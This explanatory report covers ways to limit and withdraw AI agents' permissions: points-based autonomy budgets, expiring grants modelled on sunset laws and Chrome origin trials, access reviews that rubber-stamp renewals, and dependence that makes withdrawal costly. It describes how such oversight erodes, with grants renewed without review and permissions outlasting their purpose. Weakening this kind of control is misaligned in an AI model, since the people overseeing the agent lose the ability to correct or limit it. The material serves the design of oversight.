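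Even an accurate measure can give credit for the wrong thing. In Ollerenshaw's data, the largest saving from an instrument meant to reduce burdens was about £24 million, while a narrower definition of investment advice, which ministers introduced for other reasons, saved £415 million. Similarly, the support agent's expected harm would fall in a month with fewer customers. The company should therefore free up points only when somebody withdraws a permission that the agent actually uses or adds a safeguard that works.

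### Did the budgets reduce anything?

Canada has the strongest case that its rule worked. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Annual Report for the 2024 to 2025 Fiscal Year* puts the net fall in yearly paperwork costs since 2012 at about C$91.6 million. But the number of paperwork requirements on businesses rose by about 15% between 2014 and 2024. Both figures can be right, because the count doesn't measure how much each requirement costs and includes rules that the budget doesn't cover. Still, some businesses told the government that their burden was growing. The secretariat also runs the rule it reports on, and nobody knows what regulators would have done without the rule.

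British reviews are more critical. The National Audit Office concluded that the government's approach could hit its £10 billion target while "not truly reducing costs on businesses", and that the target's scope was open to manipulation. The Regulatory Policy Committee's view deserves weight because it checked the estimates. Its *One in, some out* (2021) adds that missing the target seemed to have little effect on ministers' decisions.

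In the US, the stock of rules may have shrunk less than the official figures suggest, but agencies did issue new rules more slowly. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts 43 economically significant rules in 2025, fewer than in Biden's first year (70) or Obama's (54), but more than in the first year of Trump's first term (23). The Center attributes the slowdown to the administration's priorities, so the budget may have contributed little to it.

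An AI company has two advantages over these governments. It can enforce the cap immediately, by having the software that changes an agent's permissions block any launch without enough points. It can also see which permissions an agent uses, and so give no credit for removing unused ones. But product teams will push harder against a cap than regulators do, because adding autonomy brings them customers and revenue, whereas regulators earn nothing from adding rules.

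### Splitting and mislabeling launches

A cap gives teams a reason to make their launches look small. Splitting a launch gains them nothing if each launch counts against the cap by the harm it adds. A change that adds 21% to the agent's original harm uses 21 points as one launch, and 10 + 11 = 21 points as two. Splitting helps only if small launches are exempt. If launches under 2 points didn't count, a team could divide the same change into eleven launches of about 1.9 points each and use no points. The company should therefore count every launch, however small, and save effort by using rougher estimates for the small ones.

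Mislabeling is harder to stop. If a team calls a higher refund limit a settings change, the people who run the cap may never hear about the launch. At the end of each quarter, somebody outside the product teams should compare the agent's permissions and logs with those from the start of the quarter, and count every undeclared difference against the cap.

Teams can also declare a launch honestly but estimate its harm too low. If a grant estimated at 5 points causes 15 points of harm, the company can take the other 10 from the team's next allowance. This works for mistaken refunds, which show up in samples within months, but it wouldn't work for a data leak that might happen once in ten years. That is one reason the points don't cover such errors.

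### Safe grants that arrive late

Suppose the company has used 9 of its 10 points when, a week before the quarter ends, a team proposes a 3-point grant that would save $20,000 a month. The cap blocks the grant until the next quarter, even though it may be better than any the company made earlier in this one. The week's delay costs the company about $4,600 in savings. A grant that adds no expected harm uses no points, so the cap never blocks it.

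If the wait would be longer, the executive in charge of exceptions could let the team borrow 2 points from the next quarter, which would then have 8. The loan needs a short deadline, and one quarter is long enough for a company that launches every month. Canada gives its ministries 24 months to offset a new burden. By 2021, its fisheries ministry had missed that deadline three times and had not offset the burden in any of those cases. In 2025, three ministries were past the deadline.

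### Spending the allowance because it is there

Because unused points can't be carried over, managers have a reason to use them all before the quarter ends. A team with 4 points left in the last week of March may launch something of little value. Allowing carryover would be worse, because after three idle quarters the company could use 40 points at once, and the quarterly cap would no longer give reviewers time to learn from each grant.

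The cap on the amount outstanding gives teams a reason to hold back, because unused room under it doesn't expire. A team that uses 4 points on a trivial grant in March may not have them for a good one the following year. Each grant must also pass its own review, however many points remain.

Canadian regulators added much less paperwork cost than they were allowed to, removing more than three times what they added. Product teams are unlikely to show the same restraint, so a company should expect them to fill both caps. It should set the cap on the amount outstanding at a level of harm it would accept every month.

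## Do grants that expire unless re-justified get a real second look?

Under an autonomy budget, a grant that fits under the caps stays in force until somebody withdraws it. A sunset clause reverses that default, so a grant ends unless somebody decides to renew it. But people often renew things without examining them closely, or extend them because the review is running late. Whether expiry leads to a real second look depends largely on how the clause deals with those two problems.

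### What the clause has to specify

The support company raised its agent's refund limit from $50 to $500 in launch 4, at the start of month 4. A sunset clause for that grant could look like this.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Term | Six months, so the grant ends with month 9 |
| Owner | The head of payments, by name |
| Who decides on renewal | The committee that sets the caps |
| Evidence | Number of refunds above $50, errors in a random sample of them, fraud cases, and how often staff had to step in |
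| State after expiry | The agent pays up to $50 and staff approve anything larger |
| If the review is late | The $50 limit returns on schedule |

The length of the term matters. With twelve-month terms, the first grant would expire at the end of month 12, so all twelve grants would be in force that month and expected harm would still reach 3.14 times its original level. With six-month terms, launch 1 would come up for renewal just before launch 7.

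The company has to be able to tolerate what happens when a grant expires. If a lapse stopped all refunds, no manager would let it happen, and everyone would know that renewal was certain. Returning to the $50 limit is slower and more expensive, but customers still get their money.

The closest proposal for AI agents is the "authority lease", from *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Cyber Daily. A lease names a human owner, a narrow purpose in ordinary language, the systems, data and actions the agent may use, an end date, and the evidence required for renewal. The end date schedules a time to look at the agent again. The article argues that this is needed because people stop noticing an automated process once it has worked for a few weeks, so a pilot can take on more serious work without anyone deciding that it should.

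The piece suggests a trial with three agents on 30-day leases. Five days before each lease ends, the owner says whether the purpose still holds, whether the agent needs every permission, what exceptions occurred, and what would happen if the agent acted wrongly tomorrow. The company then counts what changed, such as the permissions it removed. The advice is sensible, but the piece includes no results from any company that has tried it.

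It also has two weak points. The owner who revalidates the lease often benefits from it, so the support company should let the owner make the case and have someone else decide. And 30 days is too short to judge permissions that an agent rarely uses. In the earlier example, the agent used the deletion permission 20 times a month, and even if all 20 uses were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

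### Why an expiring login is different

Software credentials, the digital passes that let programs into systems, also expire, sometimes within minutes. Engineers keep them short-lived so that a thief can't use a stolen one for long. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission a finite lifetime. When an agent needs a permission for longer, a controller renews it at intervals and logs each renewal. If the controller is a program, it will renew an hourly pass about 4,400 times in six months without a person reconsidering anything.

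*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of expiry. A person signs a standing delegation, which sets the agent's maximum scope and a hard end date. The delegation only allows the system to create a short-lived pass for each run, and can't itself be used to act. A sunset clause belongs on the standing delegation, because that is where a person makes a decision.

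In the five-plane design, a permission that one agent passes to another can't outlast the original. This rule for credentials is worth applying to launch grants too. At the support company, launch 10 let sub-agents issue refunds, which depends on having the sub-agents from launch 9. If the grant from launch 9 lapses, the one from launch 10 should lapse with it.

A fixed date can also come too late. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes "authorization decay", in which a permission that was right at the start becomes stale or excessive as the work changes. A permission can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. But people who are asked to reauthorize too often get tired and give broad "remember my approval" grants. A company could therefore use fairly long terms and let certain events end a grant early. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin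 and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes periodic monitoring from monitoring triggered by events. For the refund limit, the event might be a new tool, a redirected refund, or a change in who owns the grant.

### Fifty years of state sunset laws

American states have the longest record with general sunset laws. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Under these laws, an agency or board closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. The period is typically four to twelve years, as *Sunset Legislation in the States* explains, and legislative staff or state auditors usually review the agency first and recommend that it close, continue with changes, or continue as it is. Colorado gives an agency that loses its authority a year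 to wind up its work, according to a *Colorado Law Summary*.

Sunset laws did make legislatures review agencies. Woodard and Howe's *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* reported that by 1989 Colorado had re-evaluated virtually every surviving regulatory agency at least twice. But South Dakota suspended its law in 1979 and in 2012 repealed the committee reviews that had followed it, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. The Mercatus Center counted five states that had repealed their laws by 2014 and three that had never had one. Research on whether the laws work is mixed, and enthusiasm for them had faded by the 1990s, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws*.

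Texas publishes the most complete figures. Since 1977 it has conducted 603 reviews, abolishing 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 while moving or merging their work, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. So about 84% of reviews left the agency or program in place. Even when an agency does lapse, its work can continue. In 2025, the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it, but a separate bill moved the lottery and charitable bingo to another agency.

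A high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality, since most agencies probably do something the state needs. The better test is whether the reviews change the agencies that are renewed. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001. Its latest round of reviews should save about $135 million over five years. The staff estimates that a single change, placing prisoners in rehabilitation programs faster, will save over $147 million, so the round's entire net saving depends on an agency that Texas kept.

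The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and revenue since 1985, or $17 for each dollar the state gave it. That implies it cost the state only about $65 million in forty years, though the reviewed agencies also put time into each review. The commission is judging its own work, and Texas might have made some of the changes anyway. Still, a standing review body has clearly achieved more than an expiry date alone could.

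The quality of the evidence also matters. Maryland law requires reviewers to cover changes in legislation since the last review, licensing and enforcement, complaints and their outcomes, and six years of revenue and spending, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Legislative Sunset Review Provisions*. A company reviewing an agent could similarly ask what has changed since the last decision, what the agent did, who complained and what it cost.

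### When the review runs late

European pesticide law shows how a late review can undo an expiry date. The European Commission initially approves the active substance in a pesticide for up to ten years and can renew the approval for up to fifteen. If an approval is likely to run out before the Commission decides on renewal, the Commission may extend it temporarily if the delay is beyond the applicant's control. The exception is fair in principle, because a manufacturer shouldn't lose its product when the authorities are slow.

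The extensions became routine. In November 2025, the EU's General Court ruled on three of them: the fourth for glyphosate, the fifth for boscalid and the sixth for dimoxystrobin, a fungicide (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Plant protection products*, 2025). The judges held that extensions are exceptional and that the Commission may not grant them automatically or systematically. It must work out how long each review needs and extend the approval for that long, "neither more nor less". Granting short extensions and repeating them as necessary was unlawful. The Commission must also check whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for example by supplying poor data. The court annulled the Commission's refusals to reconsider the extensions, and the parties had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law.

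A late decision can leave a substance approved for years after a reviewer advises against it, as happened with dimoxystrobin. The environmental group PAN Europe, which brought that case, told Agence Europe that the decision was due by 2016 and that the country leading the review had concluded in 2017 that the substance should not be re-approved. The EU finally refused renewal in 2023, about six years after that advice, according to PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026). The Commission has continued to propose extensions since the ruling, according to PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*, although the group is an opponent of the Commission here and not neutral.

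An automatic extension lets the permission continue by default, which the expiry date was supposed to prevent. The longer the review takes, the longer the permission lasts, so its holder has no reason to hurry. The support company can avoid this by returning to the $50 limit on the due date whether or not the reviewers have finished. A pesticide has no equivalent of the $50 limit, so a regulator would find a lapse far harder to accept.

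Some extensions will be reasonable, for example if a key reviewer falls ill. The company can follow the court's reasoning by allowing one extension, long enough to finish the remaining work, and recording the reason. It should refuse if the owner's team caused the delay by sending its evidence late.

### Chrome's expiring experiments

Google's Chrome browser puts expiry dates on experimental features through origin trials. A website registers for a feature and receives a token, which switches the feature on for its visitors for a limited time. Chrome ignores expired tokens, according to Google Chrome's *Origin trials*. *Running an Origin Trial*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, limits a trial to six releases, or about 24 weeks. Before a trial starts, its developers must have a way to disable the feature remotely.

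Chrome extends an origin trial only if the feature's developers have made progress. In *Proposed changes to Origin Trial policy*, Harrelson (2022) suggested that a first extension should depend on new work, including a draft specification, outreach for feedback and progress on tests, and that later extensions should require substantially more. Under the rule Harrelson (2022) announced that April, an extension lasts up to three releases and requires one approval and substantial progress toward a finished feature. A pesticide approval, by contrast, was extended because its review had not progressed.

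Chrome also automatically disables a trial feature if it appears in more than 0.5% of all Chrome page loads, according to Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers*. This cap is meant to stop websites from depending on a feature before anyone has decided to keep it. A participant in a Chromium discussion, *Changing the "fuse" threshold to allow short-term experimentation even by large sites?*, called the cutoff "the most powerful lever we have" against dependence. An expiry date is easier to enforce when few people will notice the loss. The support company could set a similar cap by letting the agent pay the larger refunds in only one conversation in twenty during the first term, with staff handling the rest.

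Chrome has loosened both limits when somebody needed it to. The Blink API owners, who approve changes to Chrome's web engine, proposed letting one trial reach roughly 15–20% of page loads. In return, each version would last only two releases, and the developers would change the feature in ways that forced websites to update their code. When Chrome is removing a feature, websites can register for a trial that temporarily restores it. These trials have no usage cap, and Byers (2024) drafted a rule in *Add details on deprecation trial extensions* under which Chromium can extend them repeatedly, six releases at a time. So Chrome's time limits are strictest for features that few sites use yet.

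The most unusual rule appeared in *Origin Trials* (2016), a draft by the Chromium developer chasej, which called for every feature to be turned off for at least a week after its trial, even if Chrome was about to launch it for everyone. The reasoning was that websites would plan for withdrawal only if it always happened. The gap would also let the feature's developers fix a bad design, because websites would have to update their code anyway.

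Harrelson's 2022 proposal removed the gap. He argued that experience had shown no real risk in continuous service, and that the rule mostly caused worry and box-checking. Another developer, Domenic Denicola, replied that teams hoping to avoid a gap might resist good suggestions, such as a better name for a feature, because any change would break existing sites. Chromium made continuous service automatic for twelve months, after which it would re-evaluate the policy. It also added a question about unresolved design issues to the launch form.

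Practical experience supported Harrelson, but a company may have more reason to keep a gap when the permission belongs to an AI agent. A website that loses a feature for a week needs only its old code, while a company that loses its agent's refund permission needs people who still know how to approve refunds. Suspending the permission for one day each term would show whether the company has them. Chromium's guides contain rules but no count of how many trials ended on time, so they are evidence about good design more than about results.

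### Flags that nobody removes

Chrome also has a page of experimental settings, called flags, that users can switch on. *Chrome Flag Ownership*, by the Chromium developers ellyjones and avi, reported that there were about 600 flags, many of them obsolete. Each flag added another configuration to test, and old flags often stopped engineers from deleting old code. The developers gave every existing flag an expiry date about six months away and asked teams to claim the ones they still used. A flag without an owner on that date would return to its default setting and disappear from the page.

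This is a good use of expiry, because a flag that no one claims is removed without anyone having to argue that it is harmful. According to ellyjones and avi, in *Chromium Flag Expiry*, users can restore an expired flag for only two releases.

The rule does little about flags that somebody still wants. The developers assured their colleagues that owners "can always adjust" the date if their schedule changes. That is fine for flags, since the aim was to clear out abandoned ones, but an owner who can move the expiry date of an autonomy grant effectively has a permanent grant. Chromium is stricter about flags that never expire. A separate team, which controls the *flag never expire list* (2019), must approve them, and an automated test checks the list. An AI company should require the same approval and check for every change to a grant's expiry date.

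Switching a flag off also leaves its code in the product. Uber built a tool called Piranha that writes the change to delete a stale flag's code and sends it to the flag's author, who only has to check and accept it. An expired grant of autonomy similarly leaves things behind, such as credentials, stored instructions and connections to other systems. If the company tells the agent to stop paying large refunds but leaves its payment credentials in place, the permission has not really ended.

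### Why reviewers keep nearly everything

Companies already review who may use which of their systems, often because regulations require it. Managers go through lists of their staff's permissions and confirm or revoke each one. These access reviews are probably the best guide to how a renewal meeting at an AI company would go.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium and large organizations were excessive. The average answer was 22.8%, yet in an earlier case study of one company, reviewers revoked only 1.2%. If the experts' estimate held for that company, its reviewers removed at most about one excessive permission in nineteen. The 22.8% is an estimate, not a measurement, but even if the true share were half that, the reviewers would have left most of the excessive permissions in place.

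Careful review is difficult because a large organization can have hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of thousands of permissions, many with names the reviewers don't understand. Reviewers also have other jobs. They get an immediate complaint if they revoke a permission someone needs, but usually never hear of any consequences from confirming one that nobody needs. Some companies even hold reviews every quarter when the rules require only one a year, in the hope that enough managers will take part in at least one.

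Baumer and colleagues tested whether a different default would help. They gave 102 university students a fictional marketing department's permissions to review, with every answer preselected as "accept" or "reject", or left blank. The defaults significantly changed how participants revoked permissions, and the approach saved time and reduced stress. But the researchers concluded that improving the overall quality of the decisions requires more advanced means.

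This is a warning for sunset clauses, which also change the default. Expiry makes renewal an active choice, but a reviewer who ticks "renew" on forty grants in ten minutes hasn't given any of them a second look. Refusing them all would be just as thoughtless. The participants were students who had nothing to lose by revoking a permission, so managers with deadlines may behave differently. The support company has a big advantage over those managers because it has only twelve grants to consider and can describe each in a sentence.

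### Making renewals use the allowance

A cap on new grants can make renewal cost something. Suppose the support company keeps its allowance of 10 points a quarter, and every grant lasts four quarters. Any grant in force today got its latest approval, either new or as a renewal, in this quarter or one of the three before it. If renewals use the allowance just as new grants do, the company can have approved at most

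4 × 10 = 40 points

in that time, so no more than 40 points can be outstanding. In general, the ceiling is the allowance per period multiplied by the number of periods a grant lasts.

If renewals use no points, the total has no ceiling and can grow by 10 points every quarter, as if grants never expired. If a renewal uses a fraction f of the grant's points, the total approaches a higher ceiling of 40 ÷ f.

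| A renewal uses | Most points after one year | After three years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the grant's points | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of them | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| None | 40 | 120 | No limit |

With full counting, expected monthly harm can't exceed $14,000 if the estimates are right. Expiry and the quarterly allowance therefore together cap the total outstanding, and nobody has to estimate that total all at once.

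Autonomy budgets also give other teams a stake in old grants. Once the company has 40 points outstanding, renewing everything takes the full 10 points each quarter. A team that wants a new 3-point grant has to find 3 points of old ones to drop or reduce, so it has a reason to question a colleague's renewal. Nobody has that reason in an ordinary access review. The committee will hear arguments from both sides instead of only from the owner.

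The company should recalculate a grant's points at each renewal, because later launches can make an old permission more dangerous. The new figure is how much the whole agent's expected harm would fall if the grant ended. That figure is misleading when two permissions offer separate routes to the same harm. Removing only one wouldn't reduce the expected harm, so each would seem to add no risk and both would be renewed at zero points. Reviewers therefore need to assess overlapping permissions together, and the 40-point ceiling doesn't replace the full review.

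### Telling a real renewal from an automatic one

A company can check its reviews by looking at how many grants they renew. If each of the support agent's twelve grants had a 22.8% chance of being excessive, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve deserved renewal would be about 4.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the experts' 22.8% figure was for people's access, not AI agents' access. Still, a company that renews every grant year after year should suspect that its reviews are missing excessive ones.

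It can also test reviewers directly by slipping in a permission that the agent has never used and whose owner has left the company. Reviewers who renew it aren't reading the evidence.

The record of each decision should show what the reviewers considered and what they changed. If they lower the refund limit from $500 to $200 because the agent rarely needs more, that is a better sign of a second look than a long explanation of why nothing needs to change. Texas, too, got much of its benefit from changing agencies that it kept.

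The committee also has to be able to refuse renewal. If the company has no staff to approve refunds above $50, the committee will renew the grant regardless of the evidence. Refusing gets harder as people come to rely on the agent, so the first renewal is probably the easiest to refuse.

### Customers who want certainty

One objection is that customers won't build on something that might disappear in six months. Giuca (2020), in *Origin Keys extension to the Origin Trials process*, explained that his Chrome team had pulled a planned feature called Digital Goods from its origin trial at the last minute because an automatic shutoff, though unlikely, could have hurt the apps using it. He proposed a variant that would give customers a stronger guarantee of availability but still control access through a token.

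The objection is strongest against the automatic usage cutoff, since no customer can predict when other people's traffic will trigger it. A fixed date is easier to plan for. The support company can publish the date and decide on renewal two months before it, so customers learn the result while they still have time to adjust. It can also give longer terms to grants that have passed several reviews, though each extra quarter raises the ceiling on outstanding points by 10.

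The company should also be careful about what it promises customers. They mostly want correct refunds within a certain time, and few mind whether an agent or a person approves the payment. If the contract promises a refund within two working days, the agent's permission can expire without breaching the contract. But promising that the agent will handle every refund instantly would commit the company to renewing the permission.

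Business customers who connect their own systems to the agent will still face some uncertainty, and a rival that offers permanent access may win some of them. But an open-ended grant is less certain than it appears. If a fraudster starts redirecting refunds, the company will have to withdraw the permission that day, and customers who expected to keep it will have no plan for working without it.

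## Why is autonomy hard to withdraw once people rely on it?

If a committee refuses to renew a grant of autonomy after a month or two, the company can usually go back to its old way of working. After two years, the same refusal may mean hiring staff, rewriting software and disappointing customers, even if the case against the grant is no weaker. Competitors can make the withdrawal even more expensive.

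### The cost of going back

Suppose a grant lets an agent pay refunds without approval. It saves the company $10,000 a month in staff time but causes $12,000 a month in harm, so withdrawing it would gain $2,000 a month. The company also has to pay once to restore the old process, and it recovers that payment after

cost of restoring the old process ÷ (monthly harm − monthly benefit)

months. If restoration costs $6,000 in the first month, withdrawal pays for itself in 3 months. If it costs $60,000 after two years, that takes 30 months. The grant does as much net harm as before, but a manager who is judged on this year's results would withdraw it in the first case and keep it in the second.

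The invented figures below show where the increase might come from.

| What the company has to restore | After one month | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's skill at judging refunds | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Enough staff, and a process that sends them cases | $2,000 | $25,000 |
| Software that now expects an instant decision | $2,000 | $15,000 |
| Goodwill of users who liked the agent | $1,000 | $8,000 |
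| Total | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Withdrawing the grant in month 24 instead of month 1 costs the company $100,000 more. Of that, $46,000 comes from 23 more months of net harm at $2,000 each, and $54,000 comes from the higher cost of restoration.

This company would withdraw the agent's autonomy but keep the agent, which could still look up each order and recommend a decision for a person to approve. Most of the evidence on dependence comes from people who lost an AI tool altogether or had one model replaced with another, so it concerns dependence on AI and applies only partly to dependence on autonomy.

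### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the patient. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun using such software routinely, and looked only at the colonoscopies that doctors still did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

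The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. But this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

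| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after using the software than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in design might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss of skill may be temporary. That would help a company that wants to withdraw a grant. However, the Norwegian trial was too small to settle the question. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

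Both studies measure dependence on AI assistance rather than autonomy, because a doctor performed every examination and made every decision. Autonomy might weaken skills more, since staff would no longer see the cases at all, but that is a guess.

### Skills that never form

Employees who join after an agent has taken over refunds have never learned to handle them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the middle one, if it was available. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse in the last phase. Since participants chose whether to ask, the help may not have caused all of the difference.

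Outside the laboratory, the pattern depends on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this did not hold for users linked to the rosters of two major international contests. This may be because serious competitors use AI to add to their practice, while others use it to avoid practicing.

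*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI help can improve people's work while their later ability to work without it stays flat or falls. It also concludes that nobody has proved that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments measure learning in small groups, while usage data cover many people but don't record what they learned. Similarly, a company can count the refunds its agent handled, but it can't tell from its logs whether anyone hired since the launch can judge a difficult one.

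This evidence is again about dependence on AI, but it is relevant to autonomy because an approval step is only useful if the approver can recognize a wrong decision.

### Staff and software rebuilt around the agent

There is little direct evidence on staffing. The closest is *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), the research firm Gartner's advice to customers when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model in June 2026. It warns that where only a top model could do the work, a process may "fail back" to humans instead of to a weaker model, which assumes that the organization still has people to do it.

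A company that no longer needs people to approve refunds will probably give them other work and stop hiring for the job. It may also take on more business. If approving a refund takes five minutes, 2,000 refunds a month need about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. If the number of refunds has tripled by the time the company withdraws the AI system's autonomy, it will need three employees to approve them, though it never had more than one.

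Software can also depend on an agent, and the difference between relying on its autonomy and relying on AI is clearest here. Suppose an online shop's checkout system requests refund decisions from the agent and needs each one within two seconds. The system would still work if the company replaced the agent's model with another, but restoring human approval would break it, because it has no instructions for a refund that waits until Monday. The company would have to rewrite the checkout system before withdrawing the agent's autonomy, or accept failed requests in the meantime.

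### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

The research organization METR (2026) encountered dependence on AI while studying whether AI makes experienced open-source developers faster. In the experiment, which began in August 2025, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. It has data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

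METR's randomization only works if developers choose which tasks to submit without regard to AI, and many didn't. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

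The people and tasks missing from METR's new study were probably those for which AI helps most, so METR thinks its results understate the benefit. In its first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new study, tasks with AI took 18% less time for developers returning from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable and is redesigning the study.

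Pay also fell from $150 to $50 an hour between the two studies, which gave developers less reason to put up with slow work. METR believes the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it can't separate the two causes.

METR offered the developers a choice between working with AI and working without it, so their reluctance to give it up is evidence of dependence on AI, not specifically on autonomy. Many of them used coding agents, so some may have been unwilling to give up autonomy. A researcher could measure that by letting developers keep the same model but making them approve every action. Anthropic's study of Claude Code did look at autonomy, and found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually. But nobody took automatic approval away from those users to see what they would do.

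### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also become attached to a particular system. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from each consumer account when that account received GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted that there was no notice period. The change also replaced the menu of models with automatic routing, which broke some users' carefully built workflows, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Some users said they had canceled their subscriptions.

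Other users felt grief more than inconvenience. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring the model back, and on August 12 he announced that all paying users had it again. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which he described people's attachment to specific models as "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also said that suddenly removing models users depended on in their workflows was a mistake.

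OpenAI therefore reversed the withdrawal within five days, even though it considered the replacement better. But the episode is weak evidence about autonomy, because GPT-4o's users lost a familiar model rather than an agent's permission to act without them. It is also impossible to tell how much of the anger came from attachment and how much from broken workflows or the lack of warning. Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal, which would address only the lack of warning.

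### The competitive ratchet

So far the company has been deciding alone. With rivals, it can get stuck even if restoring the old process is cheap:

1. One company lets its agent pay refunds without approval. Customers like getting their money at once, and some leave other companies to join it.
2. The other companies make the same grant to keep their customers. Nobody has an advantage any longer, but every company now has the harm.
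3. Customers come to expect instant refunds.
4. A company that restored approval alone would look slow, and would lose customers to the rest.
5. Each company therefore waits for another to go first.

Suppose companies A and B both have the refund grant, with its monthly benefit of $10,000 and harm of $12,000. If only one withdraws the grant, customers worth $5,000 a month move to the other company. The table shows each company's monthly result in thousands of dollars, excluding the cost of restoring the old process.

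| | B keeps the grant | B withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the grant | A −2, B −2 | A +3, B −5 |
| A withdraws it | A −5, B +3 | A 0, B 0 |

If B keeps the grant, A loses $2,000 a month by keeping it too and $5,000 by withdrawing it. If B withdraws the grant, A gains $3,000 by keeping it and nothing by withdrawing it. A therefore keeps the grant whatever B does, and B does the same for the same reason. Both lose $2,000 a month, though both would prefer the bottom right corner, where neither has the grant. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies could escape it by agreeing to withdraw together.

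The companies are trapped only if the customers one would lose by withdrawing alone are worth more than the $2,000 a month it would save. If those customers are worth $1,000 a month, a company that withdraws alone still gains $1,000, so each would withdraw whatever the other did. Competition would still slow withdrawal, because that gain is half what the company would make if it lost no customers. The payback time therefore doubles, to 6 months in the cheap case and 60 in the expensive one.

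A harmful grant can also stay in place without a ratchet. If $3,000 of the $12,000 in harm falls on customers who never complain, the company bears only $9,000 and makes $1,000 a month by keeping the grant. It does not want to withdraw it, so an agreement with its rivals would not help.

The clearest recent example of this pressure involves access to a model rather than autonomy. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until July 7, 2026, then charge for it separately. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the period after a backlash from users. On July 12, Willison (2026) linked a further extension to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that he put in the same class. From July 20, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans with no end date. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*,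 Willison (2026) argued that competition had made the original plan untenable. He is an outside observer, and Anthropic may simply have found more computing capacity, since a shortage was its first reason for the limit. Still, Anthropic gave up its plan to withdraw access soon after a rival released a similar model.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Customers' experience in June 2026 suggests that losing an AI system can be fairly painless. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and on June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

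Anthropic's other models kept running, and requests to Fable 5 returned an error directing users to one of them, Opus 4.8, as AI Central's *Grounded* reports. StudioMeyer (2026) switched to Opus 4.8 the same night and kept working, because the project's memory and code history were stored outside the model. This is one person's account, and StudioMeyer warns that most teams relying on a single model would have had to stop.

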